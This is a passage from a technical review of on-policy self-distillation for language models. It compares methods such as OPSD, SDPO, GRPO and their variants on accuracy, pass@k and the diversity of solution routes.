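| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

The table gives changes in percentage points. SDPO's programs also passed hidden tests on the training problems, so the models had done more than fit the visible tests. But what they learned did not carry over to new problems. SDPO was ahead on the training problems after 80 steps, about where the original comparison ended, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 steps.

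The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on one domain at a time (one of the four science subjects or tool use) and tested it on all five. On the domain used for training, SDPO and GRPO reached nearly the same average accuracy (66.1% and 67.0%). Training on a science subject with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. This supports Kim and colleagues' explanation that SDPO works best when test questions closely resemble the training questions. However, SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, which may explain part of the drop.

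*Privileged, but Biased* (Harne et al., 2026) also reproduced SDPO's gains in easy settings but not in harder ones. According to Adhinarta and colleagues, the paper found that the teacher's predictions are heavily biased towards the solution in its prompt.

### Whether the updates point towards higher reward

The case for self-distillation as a substitute for reinforcement learning assumes that a teacher with a solution resembles an ideal teacher, namely the optimal policy of KL-penalised reinforcement learning that starts from the current student:

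$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that training towards this teacher changes the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning. For reverse KL, the gradient is

$$\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\left(\log Z - \frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)].$$

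The $\log Z$ term vanishes because $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ averages to zero. Lowering the divergence therefore raises expected reward, and the same holds for forward KL.

The researchers tested this by comparing each method's gradient on training problems with GRPO's gradient on held-out problems. The cosine of the angle between the two is positive if a small step should raise accuracy on the held-out problems and negative if it should lower it. For Qwen3-8B in mathematics, GRPO's cosine was +0.118 when it trained with thinking off, while the cosines for six versions of OPSD were between −0.172 and −0.157. OPSD's cosine was negative in all 24 combinations of Qwen model, thinking mode and reference. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, it was slightly positive but within the margin of error. On programming problems, SDPO's cosine was −0.167 for Qwen3-8B, +0.013 for Qwen3-14B and +0.062 for OLMo, compared with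 +0.121, +0.070 and +0.422 for GRPO.

The 24 negative results are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The researchers measured noise as the variance of the gradients across four runs, divided by the squared length of their average. With four runs, this ratio is about 4 when the gradients share no average direction. For the held-out mathematics gradient it was between 3.4 and 3.7 in the Qwen models, so around nine tenths of the squared length of the average was noise. Noise pulls the cosine towards zero, so a small value does not prove that the true alignment is weak. For each model, the six versions of OPSD share one noisy comparison gradient, so their results are not independent.

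The measurement also describes only the first step from the original weights. OPSD with a thinking teacher had a negative cosine but still greatly improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy with thinking off, which Adhinarta and colleagues attribute to the student copying the teacher's thinking style. The cosine is therefore a poor guide to the final result of training, and it does not measure diversity. It is, however, consistent with the accuracy results in showing little effect from the solution's content. For Qwen3-8B with a thinking teacher, it was −0.160 with the correct solution and −0.157 with either an unrelated solution or none.

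### Diversity, and the comparison with reinforcement learning

Some loss of diversity would occur even without privileged information. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved single-attempt accuracy, but that the original models solved more problems when allowed many attempts. In the graph task of Nicolicioiu and colleagues, models trained with ordinary GRPO also used few kinds of path. The gap in pass@k between self-distillation and GRPO therefore doesn't measure how much diversity either method has lost.

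In one experiment, Adhinarta and colleagues measured diversity by sampling eight programs per training problem from Qwen3-14B and counting how many had different syntax trees, which represent a program's structure. After 200 steps, SDPO produced fewer distinct programs than either GRPO or the original model. The two trained models had similar accuracy on these problems (51.9% for SDPO and 54.1% for GRPO), so accuracy probably does not explain the gap. This is good evidence that SDPO reduces diversity more than GRPO. But no SDPO run used unrelated demonstrations, so the experiment cannot show whether the content of the demonstrations is responsible.

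Ichihara and colleagues provide that comparison for OPSD. Each cell below gives accuracy and then pass@12. The first three rows show averages over the three competitions, and the last row covers thirty algebra problems, for which the unrelated solutions also came from algebra.

| Model | Before training | Own solution | Another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9 / 66.4 | 40.5 / 64.7 | 41.2 / 63.6 |
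| Qwen3-4B | 18.7 / 40.0 | 23.1 / 48.3 | 26.1 / 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4 / 41.9 | 31.1 / 57.2 | 41.4 / 65.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, algebra | 56.6 / 79.2 | 55.7 / 70.8 | 57.4 / 79.2 |

In Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose and pass@12 fell slightly, whichever solution the teacher saw. The drop in pass@12 is at most two or three problems out of ninety, so it may be noise. If it does reflect a loss of diversity, that loss did not require showing the teacher the problem's own solution. Accuracy rose most on problems that the original model solved some of the time. On the 22 problems it had never solved in 48 attempts, both kinds of training added only three correct answers in total.

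The algebra row is the best evidence that content can reduce diversity. Training with the problem's own solution barely changed accuracy but lowered pass@12 by 8.3 points, while another algebra problem's solution had no such effect. With geometry solutions, pass@12 was 80.0%. A similar difference appeared on AIME 2025 after the researchers moved the padding that had separated prompts from answers. With the correct solution, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 21.1% to 19.4% and its pass@12 from 46.7% to 36.7%, while both rose with unrelated solutions. But on the other two competitions, pass@12 rose with the correct solution too. The algebra drop is only two or three problems, each condition had only one training run, and the tiny cap may have affected the results.

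Qiu and Agarwal report pass@8 only for the questions used in training. On questions the original model had failed twelve times, repeated training with thinking off raised pass@8 by 25 to 48 points. But accuracy per attempt remained low. On a stricter set of questions that the model had failed sixteen times, the final students answered only 3% to 7% correctly with thinking off, whether or not their teacher had seen the solution.

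### Which explanations survive

The controls show that OPSD does not need the correct solution to produce its gains. A thinking teacher can improve a non-thinking student without any solution, and giving the teacher more of the solution does not reliably help. Higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that the student has learned reasoning from the solution.

The controls do not rule out the added context as a cause of the losses in thinking models. When teacher and student start with the same weights and thinking mode, their predictions differ only because of the added context, so any damage must originate from it. Kaur and colleagues' larger-teacher control also suggests that the solution is responsible, although it does not separate the effect of the solution's content from that of its style. Giving a thinking teacher the solution to a different problem, while the student also thinks,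 would separate the two.

The solution's content can also help in this setting. Qiu and Agarwal tested Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts predictions the teacher could make from the solution alone. With thinking enabled for both models, Purified OPSD raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while ordinary OPSD lowered it.

The feedback loop proposed by Nicolicioiu and colleagues also remains a possible explanation, because the OPSD controls use solutions from a fixed dataset and therefore don't test it. A direct test would be to run SDPO with correct demonstrations from other questions. If the loop causes the narrowing, pass@k and the number of distinct strategies should fall less than when each demonstration answers the question the student is working on.

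## Which changes to training keep the alternatives

Researchers have proposed changes to nearly every part of the training step: the divergence, the choice of tokens, the teacher's information and the direction of the update. They mostly measured average accuracy when testing these changes. Pass@k results are rare, and the most complete set comes from a method whose teacher has no privileged information.

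### The divergence

In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) trained small models to match Qwen3-8B, using reverse KL on text that the small models wrote. On AIME problems, 18.5% of positions in the teacher's answers had a token entropy of at least 1, compared with 6.8% in the answers of the trained student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They attribute the gap to reverse KL. However, the figures compare the student only with its teacher, so they don't show how many such positions the student had before training.

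Their remedy keeps the reverse-KL loss everywhere and adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain:

$$L_t = L_t^{\text{reverse}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[H_t^T > \tau]\;\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S).$$

Here $H_t^T$ is the teacher's token entropy, with $\alpha$ set to 1 and $\tau$ to 0.8. At a locked position the student learns the teacher's choice, while at a branching point the extra term penalises the student for dropping any of the teacher's likely tokens.

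The table averages their results for Qwen3-4B-Base over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, teacher-written text | 36.6% | 58.0% |
| GRPO | 41.8% | 56.5% |
| Reverse KL, student-written text | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Reverse KL plus forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 43.3% | 61.8% |

Pass@8 rose more than accuracy did at all three model sizes tested. For the 1.7B model, the advantage on AIME also grew as attempts increased from 8 to 128. This is good evidence that the student kept more ways of reaching a correct answer.

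For diversity, using forward KL seems to matter more than restricting it to uncertain positions. On four of the benchmarks, the 1.7B model averaged a pass@8 of 47.9% without forward KL, 50.7% with it at uncertain positions and 51.1% with it everywhere. Accuracy was 30.4%, 31.7% and 30.2% respectively, so the restriction mainly helped accuracy. Adding forward KL at a random fifth of positions gave a pass@8 of 46.4%, lower than adding none, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise.

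Zucchet and Linderman also found that when larger models were the teachers, forward KL raised the student's token entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Training on student-written text also raised entropy, but the choice of divergence had an effect two to three times as large. In self-distillation, the gain from student-written text may disappear because the teacher's solution may not match that text.

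The entropy rule may not work for self-distillation either. A teacher that has the solution is certain at many points where the student still has to choose, so the forward-KL term would be missing there. Adding the term anyway would teach the student the same certainty. The threshold is also high, since an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.69 in natural logarithms. A possible fix is to measure uncertainty from predictions made without the solution, and to use those predictions as the target where they are uncertain.

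DPH-RL, a reinforcement-learning method that Robert and Qader describe, does something similar for whole problems. It adds a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty for moving away from the initial model, but only on problems that model can already solve, so the student can explore on the others. The initial model was given no solutions, so its predictions still contain the alternatives that an informed teacher would drop. ReSAIL's retention penalty also holds the student close to an earlier model, but does so to keep the next teacher useful.

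### The tokens used in training

Instead of changing the loss, one can apply it only where the teacher's advice is good. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured where that is. They sampled many answers to each question, merged their shared beginnings into a tree, and estimated how often each branch led to a correct answer. Suppose the student gives token $j$ probability $p_j$, and answers that continue with it succeed with probability $s_j$. The update that raises the student's chance of success fastest changes the token's raw score in proportion to

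$$p_j\,(s_j - \bar s), \qquad \bar s = \sum_k p_k s_k.$$

Reverse KL produces an update of the same form, with the log ratio of teacher to student probability in place of $s_j$. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is positive where the teacher pushes towards success and negative where it pushes towards failure.

The ideal update is zero when all continuations succeed equally often, even if the teacher strongly prefers one of them. Training only where success rates differ would therefore remove one cause of narrowing. Another would remain, because when some continuations fail, the factor $p_j$ makes the more common of two good tokens rise faster.

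On BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages, the average score was about +0.03 for both Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation between 0.83 and 0.91, because where only two continuations are likely, each update raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so the score is always close to +1 or −1. If every point were like this, an average of +0.03 would mean that the teacher favored the better branch about 51% of the time. The teacher's guidance was more useful in wrong answers, where the 1.7B model's average was +0.058, than in correct ones, where it was +0.001.

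According to Robert and Qader, Armandpour and colleagues estimate that using only the tokens with positive scores, about half of them, would improve the signal ten to fifteen times. No training method has achieved this calculated improvement. Choosing tokens after learning which branches succeeded would greatly raise the average score even if the teacher's preferences were random. The scores also take far too much compute to use during training, since each question needs roughly 45,000 to 200,000 additional rollouts. The size of the disagreement between teacher and student takes little compute to measure, but its correlation with the score was below 0.05.

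A more practical rule is to use the teacher only on failed answers. A method called SRPO does this, and trains on correct answers with a GRPO-style reward. This should weaken the feedback loop that favors common routes, because the teacher never scores correct answers. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (Yu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of SRPO and OPSD on three mathematics competitions. SRPO scored 43.9% against OPSD's 43.2% for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.2% against 63.5% for Qwen3-4B, and 63.5% against 64.2% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was about the same, but these figures don't show whether SRPO kept more alternatives.

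DemoPSD follows the teacher closely where teacher and student roughly agree and ignores it where they strongly disagree, on the assumption that the solution has influenced the teacher too much there. Robert and Qader report that DemoPSD outperformed GRPO and SDPO, and take this as evidence that accuracy and diversity can rise together. Such a rule should protect words such as "wait", but it also discards corrections to confident mistakes. Peng and colleagues saw a similar drawback when they removed the most uncertain tokens. Training with thinking switched off prevented the loss of accuracy in Qwen3-4B. This method changes the text that the teacher scores instead of selecting tokens.

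### Critiques, hints and rubrics

A teacher with a reference solution has the information needed to find a student's mistake, but the training step doesn't require it to look for one. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the teacher's predictions still react to mistakes. They located the first error in each wrong answer and compared the teacher's reaction there with its reaction after correct sentences. To isolate the effect of the solution's content, they subtracted the teacher's reaction when given the solution to a different problem.

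They then replaced the solution with a critique that quotes each mistaken sentence and explains the error. In the table, Qwen3-1.7B scores its own answers to logic puzzles and to mathematics problems at two levels. The first figure in each cell is positive if the teacher's predictions shift more at the error than elsewhere. The second is negative if the teacher makes the student's mistaken text less likely. Both figures are measured in standard deviations of the signal over correct sentences.

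| Teacher's information | Logic puzzles | Mathematics, levels 5–7 | Mathematics, levels 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 / +0.11 | +0.14 / −0.14 | +0.07 / +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 / −0.62 | +0.99 / −0.90 | +0.78 / −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B | +0.16 / −0.07 | +0.25 / −0.14 | +0.18 / −0.07 |

The critiques also made the teacher more likely to express doubt after an error than after a correct sentence. On the logic puzzles, a word such as "Wait" or "Actually" became the teacher's most probable next token at 23.9% of positions after an error and 7.7% after a correct sentence. With the reference solution, the figure was 4.9% for both. A student that learned from the critiques might therefore continue to change course when an approach fails.

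The strongest results depend on help from a much better model. GPT-5.2 located a known error in 57% to 67% of the wrong answers, compared with 18% to 21% for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.2 was also one of the two judges that decided which errors counted, which may favor its critiques. Self-critique worked better for Olmo-3-32B-Think, whose predictions shifted by 0.40 to 0.54 at errors. These figures describe the teacher's predictions, so they don't measure what a student would learn from them.

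*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) trained students using a critic that copies the correct steps of the student's answer word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones in the student's style. According to Robert and Qader, average accuracy was 5.27 points higher than with the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than with GRPO. The reference solution changed the teacher's predictions on every token, including correct ones, while the critique changed them mainly where the student had gone wrong.

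Such a critique should also preserve unusual solution methods, because it follows the student's approach. A student that starts a geometric proof gets a corrected geometric proof instead of an algebraic one. The accuracy figures don't test this. Token entropy fell when SDPO's teacher was given the student's attempt, which is weak evidence against the idea.

A rubric also avoids prescribing an approach, because it lists what a good answer must achieve but not how to achieve it. Robert and Qader report that rubrics preserved diversity and raised token entropy even under forward KL. But accuracy improved only modestly, and human-written rubrics worked much better than model-written ones.

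### Whether a bare answer is the riskiest choice

Robert and Qader rank the final answer alone as the riskiest information to give a teacher. They argue that the student cannot reconstruct the answer and that having it leaves the teacher with nothing to deliberate about. They cite *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested several kinds of information on C-Eval, a Chinese examination benchmark. Students scored 59.5% when the teacher was given the final answer, 63.0% when it was given nothing extra and 71.3% when it was given hints for each step without the calculations.

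Kaur and colleagues found the opposite in thinking models, which lost less accuracy with the bare answer than with the full solution. Robert and Qader acknowledge this result and describe the bare answer as harmful when a strong model teaches a weaker one but as having no effect in self-distillation. Their ranking therefore rests mainly on strong-to-weak training, where the teacher can improve the student even without the answer.

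The disagreement is partly about what counts as a risk. A bare answer may teach the student very little without removing anything the student can already do. A full solution includes the answer, so it gives at least as much information about the text that follows. For a coherent model, the full solution must therefore change the teacher's predictions at least as much on average.

A bare answer also has an advantage that the ranking leaves out, which is that it doesn't favor a route. Suppose a coherent teacher knows only that its text will end in the correct answer. Its probabilities are then

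$$\pi_0(y \mid \text{correct answer}) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{P(\text{correct answer})}$$

for every text $y$ that ends in that answer, and zero for the rest. Any two correct routes keep their original ratio. In the two-route example, the student would end up with 75% on route A and 25% on route B, exactly as in the limit of reinforcement learning. This holds for both forward and reverse KL, because every teacher for the question sees the same answer.

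Real models depart from this ideal. A teacher that knows the answer may favor text that states it without deriving it, which a student cannot do on a new problem. Even so, the theory and the results on thinking models suggest that showing the teacher only the answer preserves more alternatives than showing it a full solution. A direct test would count the different solution routes that students use after each kind of training.

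### Predicting which information will help

Training a student for every kind of information takes a lot of compute, so *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) looks for measurements that predict the result before training. It compares 16 kinds of information on three sets of multi-step tasks: household tasks in ALFWorld, everyday app tasks in AppWorld, and retail customer service. The students are two instruction-tuned models and one thinking model.

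How much the extra information improved the teacher's own success did not reliably predict the trained student's success. Rank correlations between the two ranged from −0.56 to 0.96. In some tasks, the teacher could copy the end of the reference without doing the work that leads to it, which does not help a student.

Their best measurement asks whether the information makes the student's text less likely at its mistakes in particular. For each step $j$ of an attempt, it averages over the step's tokens

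$$d_j = \text{mean}_t\,\max\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{p_S(y_t)}{p_T(y_t)}\right).$$

It then subtracts the average $d_j$ at the same position in other attempts at the task and averages the difference over the steps that a judge marked as errors. The resulting measure correlated positively with the student's success in all nine combinations of student and task, but the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.94, so in some cases the measure had almost no predictive value.

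The overall size of the teacher's shift correlated strongly and positively with success in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was the thinking model on customer service, where the correlation was −0.84. This model already solved 88.9% of the tasks within four attempts, and Zou and colleagues suggest that a large shift can overwrite behavior that works. All the correlations are with success on a single attempt, so choosing information by the size of the shift could favor the kinds that reduce a model's diversity most.

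The results also complicate Robert and Qader's conclusion that hints, plans and critiques transfer best. Records of complete successful attempts generally worked better than hints in these tasks, especially for the instruction-tuned models. The best hints usually analysed mistakes and described reusable strategies. Armandpour and colleagues likewise found no context that was best everywhere. Showing the teacher a wrong solution beside a correct one lowered alignment on easier questions but gave the highest alignment on the two hardest of four AIME problems.

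### Correcting the teacher's predictions

It is also possible to show the teacher the whole solution and then adjust its predictions before the student learns from them. AR-OPD, another method in the review by Robert and Qader, mixes the predictions of a teacher that saw the full solution with those of a teacher that saw only the first half of the reasoning:

$$q = p_{\text{half}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{half}}), \qquad \lambda = 0.6.$$

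The target therefore gives every token at least 40% of the probability that the half-informed teacher gives it. If that teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.30 and the fully informed one gives it 0.01, the target is 0.126. Shortcuts that depend on the hidden solution became over 20% less frequent, but this measures leakage, not the number of routes.

ATESD adjusts how much of the reasoning the teacher sees as the student improves. Its developers found that showing the teacher all of it was not always best, and that the teacher and student disagreed more when the teacher saw more. Average accuracy rose by 0.95 to 2.33 points on three Qwen3 models.

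To estimate what the solution contributes by itself, *Purified OPSD* (2026) adds a teacher that sees the solution but not the question. In outline, and leaving out any tuning constants, the target for token $v$ is

$$q(v) \propto p(v \mid \text{question})\;\frac{p(v \mid \text{question, solution})}{p(v \mid \text{solution})}.$$

If the solution makes "Wait" unlikely whether or not the question is present, the fraction is close to 1 and the word keeps roughly its original probability. In principle, a preference for the demonstrated route should also cancel out, since the model would show that preference when given the solution alone.

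*Purified OPSD* reports that its method improved accuracy on four thinking models and kept their reflective reasoning. Qiu and Agarwal independently compared the purified target with the ordinary one on an OLMo model, keeping everything else the same. After 100 steps, accuracy was 58.5% with the purified target and 52.4% with the ordinary one, compared with 55.8% before training. The purified target was better in all three runs. This is strong evidence that correcting the target prevents the loss of accuracy, but the test did not measure diversity.

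### The direction of the update

In ordinary self-distillation, the teacher can lower the probability of a token even in a correct answer. Yang and colleagues, whose criticism of leakage appears earlier, designed Self-Distilled RLVR to prevent this. As *H²SD* (2026) sets out the rule, an answer gets a credit $A$ from a checker, as in GRPO, and each token's share depends on the log ratio $\Delta_t$ of teacher to student probability:

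$$\hat A_t = A\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\big], \qquad w_t = e^{\operatorname{sign}(A)\,\Delta_t}.$$

With the usual settings, the bracket is always positive, so the checker's result determines whether a token's probability is pushed up or down, and the teacher affects only the size of the push. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a correct answer gets between $0.9A$ and $1.1A$, however much the teacher's prediction differs from the student's.

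Adding the two signals gives no such guarantee. Zou and colleagues used the weighted sum $\lambda A_{\text{GRPO}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{OPSD}}$, which outperformed GRPO alone on single attempts. But suppose a correct answer has a credit of 1 and contains a "but" with a log ratio of −12.7, as in Kaur and colleagues' example. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the sum is $0.9 - 1.27 = -0.37$, so training makes the word less likely even though the answer is correct.

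Self-Distilled RLVR can still favor the demonstrated route, because its tokens may get up to 1.22 times the credit of other correct tokens at these settings. This effect stops when every answer in the group is correct, since $A$ is then zero, whereas ordinary self-distillation continues to favor the common route. The teacher's weighting may also add little, because Maniparambil and colleagues found that the reference solution barely affected the log ratio at mistakes. The main benefit for diversity probably comes from letting the checker set the sign of the credit. GRPO with a diversity reward goes further by directly rewarding unusual correct answers, and it clearly increased the number of routes in the graph task.

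Shen and colleagues reverse the teacher's signal in a method called Anti-SD. Where $u_t$ is the log ratio of teacher to student probability, the credit is

$$A_t = A - \frac{\lambda}{2}\big[\log(1+e^{u_t}) - \log 2\big].$$

The bonus for tokens that the teacher makes less likely is limited, but the penalty for tokens it makes more likely is not. For example, a "Wait" with a log ratio of −20 gains about $0.35\lambda$, while a token with a log ratio of +5 loses about $2.2\lambda$. The method turns off the extra term when the teacher's median entropy falls too low, so it doesn't push harder when the model becomes more certain.

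The bonus for moving away from the teacher rewards errors as well as good alternatives. A teacher given a solution that uses route A assigns low probability to both route B and errors, so only the checker's reward separates them. *Rebellious Student* (2026) also reverses teacher signals to encourage exploration, starting from the rule of Self-Distilled RLVR.

The preference-based method of Yu, Liao and colleagues, PBSD, starts from a target that combines the teacher with a reward:

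$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_T(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

A reward for correctness would make errors rarer without changing the teacher's ratio between two correct routes, so any loss of diversity already in the teacher would remain. But PBSD does not check whether answers are correct. It samples one answer from the teacher and one from the student, treats the teacher's as better, and trains the student to prefer it. The student's answer counts as worse even when it is correct and uses a route that the teacher rarely uses.

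If a question has only one solution, the average update in this training is also zero once the student matches the teacher, because both answers then come from the same distribution. PBSD may approach the teacher more steadily than OPSD, but its practical rule does not move the student past the teacher towards a more varied target.

PBSD averaged 65.2% on three competitions with Qwen3-8B, compared with 64.2% for OPSD and 61.5% before training. OPSD's accuracy peaked and then declined, but PBSD's did not. The researchers say that PBSD preserves exploration, but they base this on accuracy and answer length. OPSD also improved the model in these runs, so they don't test PBSD under the conditions in which OPSD damages thinking models.

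### When narrowing is cheap and when it is expensive

Narrowing does little harm when a task has one acceptable answer, the questions the model gets in use resemble those in training, and it gets one attempt, as in choosing the right call to a software tool. Robert and Qader cite *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which found that distilling full reasoning helped on tasks with short reasoning, such as tool use, but harmed mathematics and science. When a model learned one task after another, SDPO specialised quickly and then collapsed, while reinforcement learning retained more.

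Losing diversity does much more harm when a checker can pick the correct answer from several attempts. For Qwen3-4B-Base, training with forward KL on teacher-written text gave 4.9 points lower accuracy than reverse KL on student-written text, but 1.3 points higher pass@8. The less accurate model is therefore slightly more useful to someone who can test eight attempts at a program.

Narrowing also hurts later reinforcement learning, which can reinforce only answers that the model still produces. If the only route that solves a problem has a probability of 2%, a group of eight rollouts contains it 15% of the time. If self-distillation lowers the route's probability to 0.2%, a group contains it only 1.6% of the time, so the model gets a useful signal from the problem about a tenth as often.

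A second route can still be useful when a question has one correct answer, because a new problem may block the first route, as the harder graphs did in the graph task.
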